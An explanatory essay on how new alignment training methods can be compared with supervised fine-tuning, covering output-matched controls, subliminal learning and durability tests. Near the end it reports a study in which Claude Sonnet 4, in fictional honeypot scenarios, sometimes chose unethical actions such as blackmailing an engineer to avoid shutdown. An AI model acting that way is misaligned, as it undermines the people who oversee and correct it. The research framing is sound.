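# When a new alignment training method differs from supervised fine-tuning on chosen outputs

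## What supervised fine-tuning does, and four ways another method can differ from it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a standard way to change how a language model behaves after its initial training. A developer collects prompts, pairs each with the kind of response the model should give, and trains the model until those responses become likely. Developers use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and to make assistants refuse dangerous requests or stop agreeing with whatever the user believes.

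Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed many alternatives to SFT. Some of these methods compute their training signal from vectors inside the model instead of from its text. Others add vectors to the model during training, or train it to act as if it had read a prompt that has been removed. Researchers usually argue that such a method achieves something SFT on well-chosen responses cannot. This claim can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what SFT does inside a model.

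### Next-token prediction and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a response, software samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine what probabilities it computes for a given text. Pretraining adjusts the weights over a huge body of text to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

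SFT keeps that objective but uses different text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it in *Speech and Language Processing* as ordinary next-token prediction training on instructions and their correct responses. The datasets typically contain thousands of examples, so SFT costs a small fraction of what pretraining does.

The computation passes through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer l is roughly

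hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the feed-forward part works on each position alone. The residual stream and the other intermediate vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states, which, unlike the weights, change from prompt to prompt. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, zₖ for each token k in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

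### The push at the output

For a prompt x and a target response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is zero when the model gives the target token probability 1 and grows as that probability falls. At every step, the model's input includes the earlier tokens of the target response, not tokens the model generated.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent: it works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves the weight the other way. At the logits the gradient has a very simple form, which Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, use to compare variants of SFT:

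∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

Here p is the predicted probability and q is the target, which in plain SFT is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives 0.2 to Canberra, 0.5 to Sydney and 0.3 to Melbourne. The gradients, p − q, are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Canberra's logit therefore gets an upward push of 0.8, and the logits of the two wrong cities get downward pushes of 0.5 and 0.3, which also add up to 0.8. *SoFT* (2026) uses this equality to measure how much of the SFT signal a gentler loss retains. When Canberra's probability reaches 0.99, the push on its logit is only 0.01. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) tracks this decline over the course of training.

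Xie and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to derive a target from a loss. Any differentiable loss on output tokens has some gradient g at the logits, so it implies a target q = p − g. On this view, many published refinements of SFT, such as giving less weight to doubtful tokens or penalising drift from the original model, amount to ordinary SFT towards a softer target. The losses differ, and the difference may be useful, but they all act on the model through its output probabilities.

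A penalty on drift is usually a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is defined as KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37. When the target responses are samples from a second model, called the teacher, SFT minimises KL(teacher‖student), the forward direction.

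The reverse direction is used with a different source of text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token. Training is called on-policy when the text is sampled from the model as it currently is, and off-policy when the text was fixed beforehand or written by another model. SFT is normally off-policy, and Thinking Machines point out that the student therefore practises only in contexts the teacher would produce, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its training, where further mistakes are more likely. But SFT can also use the model's own text. A developer can sample responses from the model, keep the good ones and fine-tune on those, and if the sampling is repeated during training, the data stay close to on-policy.

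### How the push reaches the inside

It is tempting to picture SFT as a method that changes what a model says and leaves the rest alone. In fact the output error travels backwards through every layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight w in the model is

∂L/∂w = Σₜ Σₖ (pₜₖ − qₜₖ) · ∂zₜₖ/∂w

that is, the output error at each position and token, times the sensitivity of that logit to the weight. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) works this out for a simplified attention model, following the error from the output logits back through the softmax inside the attention mechanism to the attention weights. So SFT does reshape the inside of a network, but (leaving aside housekeeping such as weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little) every change there comes from an error at the output.

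A model with a single hidden number h illustrates how supervised fine-tuning can differ from another method. If h feeds the target's logit with strength 0.5, an output error of −0.8 in supervised fine-tuning produces a gradient at h of 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4. When the target's probability has climbed to 0.99, the gradient is only −0.005, and it would be zero if the logit did not depend on h. A representation loss is a training objective computed on activations instead of output tokens. If that loss is (h − 3)² and h is currently 1, its gradient at h is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, however good the output already is and however weakly the logit depends on h.

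In a full-sized model, the gradient of a representation loss at one layer flows from that layer back towards the input, so the loss doesn't update the weights in higher layers. The outputs may still change, because the higher layers now receive different activations. The size of the change depends on what those layers do with them.

Which weights are free to move is a separate choice from the loss. Full fine-tuning moves all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

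W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

A and B are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA with rank 16 trains 131,072. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized SFT datasets if the developer gets a few settings right. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning can be used with either kind of loss.

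### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says a method differs from SFT may mean any of four things: it changes the weights differently when given the same data, the finished model has different internals, the model behaves differently on prompts it never trained on, or its behaviour is more durable under further training. Some of these differences imply others. If two models with the same architecture and starting point behave differently on even one prompt, their weights differ, so training must have changed those weights differently. But a different weight update doesn't guarantee different behaviour or durability.

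Two training methods can use different updates and still produce the same model, as a predictor with one weight shows. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the right value is 3. The first gradient has size 6 under a squared-error loss and size 1 under an absolute-error loss, but with suitably small steps both losses bring the weight to 3. Training a large network can end at many different sets of weights, so two losses will rarely give exactly the same result. Even so, an unfamiliar formula in a paper's method section shows only that the updates are new.

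Differences in internals can also have no effect on behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, would change the stream's coordinates but not the model's predictions. Under plain gradient descent, the rotated model would even respond to further training in the same way, because its gradients rotate too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six post-training methods on three model families and found that each method left a distinct signature in the internal representations, though a given method's signature varied from one family to another. This is good evidence about internals, but it leaves open whether the models would act differently in a situation that matters.

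A closer case is consistency training, which trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain version. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares a version that matches output tokens, which is plain SFT, with one that matches activations. The two reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, about equally well, but they changed the network in different ways. In one of the models, training on tokens pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart, while training on activations barely lowered the token loss.

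Models can also differ when they are trained with the same loss function. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on six classification tasks with both techniques and reached equivalent accuracy. The LoRA models' weight matrices had strong new directions unlike any in the pretrained ones, which the fully fine-tuned models almost never had. The LoRA models also forgot less of their pretraining, but when the researchers trained models on six tasks in a row, the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster. The new directions seem to contribute to forgetting. In one Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, scaling down the strongest of them in each matrix reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Researchers who train a new method with LoRA and its SFT baseline without it could therefore attribute to the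 method a difference that LoRA caused.

Durability is the hardest of the four differences to see, because two models can pass the same tests and still behave differently after further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, and in both cases the KL divergence from the oracle fell towards zero. Next they fine-tuned all the models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the other was about as slow as the oracle. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate they tried, and again when the unwanted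 skill was multiplication and division. Both students had trained only on outputs. Small differences in their outputs may have remained, since the divergence did not reach zero, but their different starting weights are a more likely explanation for so large a gap.

Smaller networks allow a cleaner test. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes an "imposter" network that draws a skull. It returns the right colour for every pixel coordinate, which covers all its possible inputs, but it handles the two sides of the face through separate, tangled pathways, where a well-organised network would represent the symmetry once. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) reports tests of whether such a difference matters. In the simplest, one network computed the V-shaped function |x| by a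 hand-built symmetric mechanism, and others learned it by ordinary training. Twenty times, the researchers fine-tuned each network on only the right half of the function, towards a flatter V and then back, and checked the left half. The hand-built network kept its shape much better than the trained ones.

In other experiments, Lehman and Stanley added a representation loss to the initial training, which penalised hidden units for responding differently to mirror-image inputs. Forgetting fell even though later fine-tuning used only the ordinary loss. It fell by 47% in a network that draws a butterfly, but rose when the added loss enforced the wrong symmetry. So a loss on activations can make what a network has learned more durable, which matching its outputs does not guarantee. However, the networks were tiny, and the hand-built network lost its advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth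 with no such symmetry. The researchers also knew in advance which regularity to build in, whereas nobody can yet specify the corresponding regularity for honesty in a language model.

Good generalisation does not imply durability either. Suppose two methods each teach a model to refuse harmful requests in English, but only the first method's refusals carry over to Welsh. If fifty steps of training on harmful answers then remove the refusals from both models, the first method generalised better, but its refusals were no more durable.

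### Same probabilities, same behaviour

A language model acts only by emitting tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If two models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to three successive tokens, both produce that string 36% of the time, even if their hidden layers differ. This also holds for models that browse the web or run code, since the results of those actions come back as more input. Two models with equal output probabilities on every possible input therefore behave identically under the same sampling settings. An observer could still tell them apart by reading their activations, altering those activations or training the models further.

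A behavioural advantage over SFT must therefore show up on some particular input. If the new method and SFT have produced the same probabilities on the training prompts, that input lies outside the training set. Almost all possible inputs do. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different twenty-token prompts, and an SFT dataset covers a few thousand. SFT also sets targets only along the written response, so even on a training prompt, the model's behaviour after it departs from that response is untrained.

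Some untrained prompts are new questions of a familiar type. Others are out-of-distribution, meaning their kind did not occur in training, such as a request in another language, or a long task with tools after training on short chats. Equal scores on the familiar type are weak evidence of equal scores on out-of-distribution prompts, where advocates of new methods mostly expect an advantage. A natural check is to train a copy of the original model by SFT on outputs from the model trained with the new method, then test whether that model still does better than the copy on these prompts.

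### The methods that claim to differ

The claim comes up for these families of methods:

- Losses on hidden states train activations directly, for instance to make a model more honest or to keep its alignment intact while it learns something else.
- Consistency training asks for the same response with and without an irrelevant cue, by matching either outputs (BCT, bias-augmented consistency training) or activations (ACT, activation consistency training).
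- Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's activations to make it fail and trains it to give the right output anyway; circuit breakers, a related technique, train a model to divert the activations that lead to harmful text.
- Context distillation trains a model without a prompt to behave as it, or a teacher, does with the prompt.
- On-policy methods have the model learn from its own current samples.
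- Steering adds a vector to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and some researchers treat it as a substitute for changing the weights.
- Preventative steering and inoculation prompting add a vector or a prompt that evokes an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, so that the weights absorb less of the trait.

Advocates of new alignment training methods usually promise better generalisation. That is the property that matters for alignment, because developers can write examples for only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet. Some evidence suggests that adding good examples to SFT has limits. *Selective Generalization* compared seven training methods and found that mixing alignment data into a fine-tuning run did not stop the model from generalising in a misaligned way. Giving those data enough weight to prevent this reduced performance on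 the task. However, the alignment data were a fairly weak proxy, so the result may reflect the data as much as the method.

SFT is more convenient, however. It needs text and standard training code, whereas a method that works on activations needs access to the model's layers during training and a decision about which ones to train. Irpan and colleagues judged their token-matching version easier to put into production for this reason. They had expected activation matching either to be too hard to train or to clearly beat SFT, but at best it did slightly better.

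## Experiments that can tell two training methods apart

Differences in behaviour, in internals and in durability each call for their own experiments.

### The output-matched control

The simplest comparison sets a model trained with the new method against one trained by SFT on some existing dataset. That changes two things at once: the training signal and the responses the models learn from. If the new method's model turns out more honest, the reason may be that the SFT dataset contained poor answers. An output-matched control removes this explanation:

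1. Train the original model with the new method. Call the result A.
2. Sample A's responses to the training prompts.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those responses with SFT. Call the result B.
4. Check that A and B behave alike on new prompts of the trained kind.
5. Compare A and B on out-of-distribution prompts.

If A does better in the last step, it learned something that B did not learn from A's responses to the training prompts. If the two tie, SFT on those responses is enough for the behaviour tested, although the responses still had to come from a model trained with the new method. The method may then be most useful for generating SFT data.

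Without the check in step 4, A could outperform B merely because B had too few responses to learn from. Researchers can compare the two models' scores, or average KL(A‖B) over the tokens of A's responses. A low average can hide a large difference at a few tokens. For example, a divergence of 2 at one token in a hundred and 0 at the rest averages 0.02, but that one token may determine whether the model refuses. Training another copy on the original model's responses helps show what fine-tuning on model-written text does by itself. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used control students of this sort.

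Two models can match very closely on the prompts they were trained on and still differ greatly elsewhere. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used small networks with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised digits with 55% accuracy, although it had never trained on them. For a second student, they removed the part of each gradient that would also have improved digit recognition, and accuracy was 10%, which is chance. Yet both students matched the teacher's spare outputs so similarly that their KL curves looked the same. This setting is extreme, because three numbers computed from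 noise constrain a network far less than written responses do.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a lab has a new method for getting a model to admit when it does not know something. The lab trains models on trivia questions and tests them out-of-distribution on long research tasks. Models trained with methods A and B do equally well on new trivia questions, but on the research tasks A's models admit ignorance in 80% of the cases where they should, and B's in 60%. Each figure is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviation across runs is 8 percentage points for both methods.

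Each average has a standard error of 8/√5, or about 3.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.6² + 3.6²), or about 5 points. The 20-point gap is about four times that, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With one run of each model, the standard error would have been about 11 points, and the same gap would have been much weaker evidence.

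The lab should vary the seed for sampling A's responses as well as the seed for training B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found in teacher-student experiments that the seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the training seed. Ideally, the lab would train five versions of A and a separate B for each.

Now a colleague writes a better SFT dataset, with more varied questions and responses that explain what information is missing. Five models trained on it average 78%, again with a standard deviation of 8. The gap to A is 2 points, with an interval from about −10 to 14.

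The first experiment still shows that A's responses to trivia questions did not teach B everything A had learned. But the lab can no longer say that SFT cannot do what its method does. It can say that the method reached 80% without anyone having to write better data, which may or may not be worth the extra engineering. The colleague has not shown that the two are equal, either. They would need 128 runs of each to bring the standard error down to 1 point.

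If ten datasets were equally good and the colleague reported whichever scored best on the research tasks, luck alone would add about 5.5 points to the reported average. Choosing the dataset on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another avoids this, and the new method's settings should be chosen the same way. If the new dataset contains research tasks, the test is no longer out-of-distribution for the SFT model. Still, SFT results can vary a good deal with the data, so beating SFT on one dataset is weak evidence that the new method beats SFT in general.

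### Subliminal learning

The control treats A's responses as text that anyone could have written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model's outputs can carry more than a reader can see, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the standard experiment. They told a teacher model that it loves cats and had it continue lists of numbers, discarding any continuation that contained anything but numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 25,800 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA answered "cat" 87% of the time, while one trained with full fine-tuning did so 3% of the time.

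This matters because B starts from the same weights as A did. If A and B tie, the reason may be a hidden signal in A's responses, and training on human-written responses with the same meaning might produce a worse model. The tie would then show that SFT on A's samples is enough, but not that SFT on well-chosen text is. If A wins, the result is harder to dismiss, because A won even though subliminal learning tends to make B more like A. Feng and colleagues found that more data and stronger penalties on weight changes both increased the transfer, so a control that uses many samples and a low LoRA rank is especially prone to it.

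Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, reduce its core to two equations. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the teacher's movement away from them. Let J be a matrix that records how sensitive each output on the student's training prompts is to each weight. If Δ is small, then

change in the teacher's outputs ≈ JΔ

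and a student at θ₀ that takes one gradient step to match those outputs moves in the direction

JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative and is positive whenever the teacher's movement changed its outputs on those prompts at all. So the student moves at least partly towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its output on the training prompts is a + b, and its fondness for cats depends only on a. If the teacher's a rises by 2, its output also rises by 2. The student is trained only on that output, so both of its weights rise equally, and it becomes fonder of cats. But the theorem guarantees only that the student moves towards the teacher overall, not in every trait. If the teacher's a had instead risen by 1 and its b fallen by 3, its output would have fallen. Both of the student's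 weights would then have fallen, making it less fond of cats even though the teacher had become fonder of them.

The theorem assumes a shared starting point, a small movement by the teacher and a single small step by the student. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the sensitivities in J change during training. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, the gradient for matching the spare outputs and the gradient for recognising digits were still positively aligned on 78% of steps. The alignment was slight (a mean cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but its effect added up over training. In Zhang and Chen's small networks, the student's performance first rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the starting point.

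A student with different starting weights has a different sensitivity matrix, J′, so its first step, in the direction J′ᵀJΔ, has no systematic relation to the teacher's movement. This suggests that we could tell the explanations apart by fine-tuning another model, C, on A's responses, where C has similar abilities but comes from a separate pretraining run. C should gain about as much as B if the benefit comes from what the responses mean, and much less than B if it comes from a hidden signal. C's gain should be measured against a copy of C fine-tuned on the original model's responses.

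The separation is imperfect. Tang and colleagues tested it with number sequences on Pythia-160M, a small open language model with versions that differ in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In the larger OLMo models, the median gain fell less, from 9.6 points to 2.5 when both the starting weights and the pretraining text differed. So a slight gain in C is weak evidence that the meaning of the text is responsible, but a gain as large as B's would be good evidence.

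The test also requires C to learn from sampled text. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full output probabilities instead, students that shared the teacher's starting weights had no consistent advantage. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, and a student can learn from that regardless of its starting weights.

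Experimenters can also have an unrelated model paraphrase A's responses before training B on them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which paraphrasing the data, or shuffling the numbers, destroyed the signal. But Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, random numbers drawn with the teacher's frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, so a paraphrase that keeps the words A uses most often might preserve some of the signal. A paraphrase can also lose wording that a reader would have found useful.

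### Equal strength, and strength zero

Most methods have a setting that controls how strongly they act, and a comparison can depend on those settings. Suppose one method cuts harmful answers to 5% but makes the model refuse 25% of harmless requests, while SFT cuts harmful answers to 15% and makes the model refuse 5% of harmless requests. The first method may be better, or it may just be set to act more strongly. Researchers can adjust both methods until their side effects are equal and then compare the main effect. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a harmless trait as the yardstick. The result depends on which side effect researchers choose, since two methods that cause equally many needless refusals may reduce the model's mathematical ability by different amounts.

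A method and its SFT baseline each need their own search for good training settings, with the same budget, because poorly tuned settings can distort a comparison. For example, Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately at each rank, subliminal learning was strongest at rank 1 and declined as rank increased. They also found it with full fine-tuning when they used far more data.

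Another control is to set the strength of the method's added ingredient to zero. Preventative steering replaces a hidden state h with h + εv during fine-tuning, where v is the steering vector and ε its strength, so with ε = 0 it is plain SFT on the same data. A loss of the form L(SFT) + λ·L(representation) reduces to SFT when λ = 0. Latent adversarial training whose targets are responses also reduces to SFT as its perturbations shrink to zero. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between zero and full strength must come from the added ingredient.

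A placebo can show whether the content of a training method's added ingredient matters. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on malicious responses while adding either a random vector of the same length as the real steering vector or a neutral prompt. The model trained with the random vector expressed 98% as much malice as one trained with no defence, and the model trained with the neutral prompt expressed 95% as much.

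However, the zero-strength run is SFT on the method's own data, which may be data nobody would choose for SFT. Outperforming a model fine-tuned on malicious responses, for instance, shows that the steering vector works, but not whether SFT on a cleaned dataset would have worked just as well.

### Comparing losses and activations

To find out whether two losses train a model in the same way, researchers can train on one and record the other. A small step of size η on loss L₁ changes L₂ by about

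−η ∇L₁ · ∇L₂

so L₂ falls when the two gradients point in similar directions and barely moves when they are at right angles. Irpan and colleagues used this test to show that matching tokens and matching activations train a model differently. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended it to four losses. They note that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each loss has its own scale. The test is good evidence that the updates differ, but not that the finished models will behave differently.

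A related test compares how training moved the activations. Gautam and colleagues ran the model Gemma 3 4B before and after training on 300 exam questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each method they computed the average shift,

Δ = average over prompts of (h after training − h before training)

and measured the cosine similarity between the shifts. Three methods that match internal states had shifts with an average similarity of about 0.75 to 0.79 in the middle of the network. The shift from BCT, which matches outputs by SFT, had a similarity near zero to all of them.

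These numbers need two baselines. The first is a random direction. In the 2,560 dimensions of these activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The researchers also added the shifts to the model's activations, and any large enough push can disturb an answer, so they gave the random direction the same length as the real shifts. The second baseline is a model fine-tuned on generic instructions, which shows how much of a shift comes from fine-tuning itself.

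*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that SFT on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. Adding that shift to a model's activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. If a new method's training data includes pretraining text and the SFT baseline's does not, the data alone could make the two models' shifts differ.

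A user's suggestion made Gemma 3 4B choose the wrong answer 52 percentage points more often both before and after BCT, whereas activation matching reduced the effect to almost zero. Gautam and colleagues conclude that BCT makes a different correction inside the model, but these results suggest a simpler explanation, that the comparison was largely between models that had learned to resist suggestions and one that had not. An output-matched control would have avoided this, because both models would have resisted suggestions before anyone compared their activations.

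Patching tests whether a difference in activations causes a difference in behaviour. Researchers run two models on the same prompt, copy an activation from one into the other, and let the second model finish the computation. Gautam and colleagues copied a single activation at layer 26 from a model trained by activation matching into the original model. This corrected the original model's answers on 78% of the questions that only the trained model had got right.

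That is a large effect, but it was measured on questions where training had already helped. Layer 26 is also late in the network, where activations may already contain the answer. At the extreme, copying the final layer's activation at the last position would exactly reproduce the trained model's next-token prediction, regardless of the training method.

Patches in early layers are more informative about mechanism. Nief and colleagues copied feed-forward outputs from the first half of the layers of a model that had acquired an animal preference into a model that had not. The preference appeared when they patched any of several positions in the prompt, but not when they patched only the last one. The signal therefore had to pass through attention before it affected the answer.

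### Why internals and generalisation can come apart

An internal difference changes behaviour only if later layers respond to it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, added various steering vectors to a teacher and fine-tuned students on the text it produced. With LoRA, the students' activations moved in the direction of the teacher's vector every time, even when the vector was random. But the students picked up a recognisable trait only when the vector could produce that trait in the original model.

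It is also unsafe to infer similar generalisation from similar internals, because researchers measure activations on a limited set of prompts, at a few positions and layers, and usually average them. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on number sequences under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that called it ChatGPT. Under that prompt, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 98% of responses, compared with 1% under a prompt that used its real name, Qwen. Comparing activations only under the Qwen prompt could easily have missed the preference.

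Internal measurements are therefore more useful for deciding where to test behaviour than as a substitute for testing it. For example, if a method's activation shift disappears whenever the system prompt changes, the next experiment should compare how A and B behave under a different system prompt.

### Further training

To test durability, researchers train A and B further on the same new data and measure the behaviour at intervals. The new data can be an attack, such as examples of harmful answers, or ordinary material that a later developer might use. The two models should begin with equal scores, or the comparison will mix durability with initial strength. If A starts at 95% and B at 80% and both lose 20 points, A still scores higher at the end, though it was no more durable. Repeating the test at several learning rates also helps, because a low enough rate can make any model look stable.

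An attack needs a neutral comparison, because training on unrelated data can also weaken a learned behaviour. Gautam and colleagues studied models that had learned harmful behaviour tied to a particular prompt. When they restored the prompt, 29% to 40% of responses were misaligned. One more epoch of SFT on 200 ordinary instructions, unrelated to the behaviour, partly reduced that rate. If a safety behaviour fades after training on harmful examples, some of the loss may likewise come from further training of any kind. Training a second pair of models on neutral data would show how much.

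The output-matched control suits this test well because A and B share their starting weights. In the relearning experiments with Korean text, the student's starting weights greatly affected how fast the removed skill came back. Since A and B don't differ in this respect, if one loses the behaviour sooner, the cause must be something that happened in training.

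## How much supervised fine-tuning varies with its data

Two SFT runs can share a loss, a starting model and the behaviour they demonstrate, yet produce models that behave very differently. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios called honeypots, where an AI with a goal comes across an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model chose the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. The researchers then generated many similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. Fine-tuning the model on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%.

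For another dataset, they sampled responses with extra instructions, which they removed before training. These responses more often reasoned about the model's values instead of simply ignoring the temptation. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%, even though the model did the right thing in every response in both datasets.

A new method that reached 8% would have beaten SFT on the first dataset and lost to SFT on the second.

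### Prompts that never change

Reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model when its own responses get good results, has a reputation for generalising better than SFT. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of the gap to the SFT datasets. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two tasks, one of which was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The Sokoban training set had 3,981 positions from 6 × 6 grids with one box, each paired with a correct next move. Every prompt called the moves up, down, left and right.

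At test time the researchers renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gave the new names in the prompt. Both models solved more than 90% of the familiar puzzles and none of those with renamed moves. To find out why, the researchers built a fake version of the test that asked for numbers in the prompt but accepted only the original words when scoring. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the names in the prompt. Those names had never varied in training, so they had never helped to predict the answer.

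The researchers then made a dataset in which each prompt assigned four random words to the moves. Qwen now solved 84% to 92% of the puzzles with renamed moves, and none in the fake version. This did not help with harder puzzles, which had a larger grid, a second box or both. For those, the researchers added reasoning traces, in which the model works through the problem before it answers. The results for Qwen were as follows, with the last two columns each averaging three tests:

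| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 39% |
| SFT, varied names | 91% | 88% | 32% |
| SFT, reasoning traces | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| SFT, varied names and reasoning traces | 100% | 98% | 57% |
| RL after a short SFT phase | 90% | 67% | 27% |

The other task was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. After training on answers alone, with every face card worth 10, Llama scored 0% when face cards were worth 5 or 7. Varying the values in training raised these scores to 64% and 72%. But when face cards were worth 12, more than any card in training, the model trained on varied values scored only 10%. Adding reasoning traces raised that to 90%.

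So the failure on renamed moves came from the dataset, not from the SFT loss. The comparison with RL is less certain. Llama solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles after RL, which suggests that the run went badly. On five-card problems, it did better with RL than with the best SFT dataset (37% against 23%). The reasoning traces also came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after RL training on each task. SFT therefore matched RL partly by training on responses from an RL-trained model, much as in an output-matched control. The varied dataset also changed what the test measured, because the model had now seen renaming in training, although the names in the test were still new.

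Lin and colleagues also tried changing the loss and leaving the data alone. They added a penalty on the distance between the weights θ and the original weights θ₀:

L = L(SFT) + α‖θ − θ₀‖²

With this penalty at α = 0.5, Llama's success on three tests with renamed moves rose from 0% to between 48% and 67%, while its success on familiar puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. SFT with varied names and no penalty did better, scoring 85% to 91% on the same tests and 91% on familiar puzzles. The two experiments trained for different numbers of epochs, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. A paper that compared the penalty only with SFT on fixed prompts could still have reported a large gain in generalisation.

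### Reasons as well as answers

The honeypot transcripts closely resembled the test, so Kutasov and colleagues wanted data that did not, because success would then be better evidence of generalisation. In their "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice in a chat, whereas in the honeypots the model faces the dilemma and acts through tools. Three million tokens of advice lowered the misalignment rate to about 1%, about the same rate as with 85 million tokens of honeypots with good reasoning.

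The advice worked only when the responses were good enough. Claude drafted each response under a prompt based on its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. When they skipped a similar revision of the users' questions, the rate was 2%, which was not clearly different from the rate with the revision.

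The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on honeypots improved the honeypot scores but not the audit results. An SFT baseline trained on examples close to the test can therefore score very well on that test and still generalise badly.

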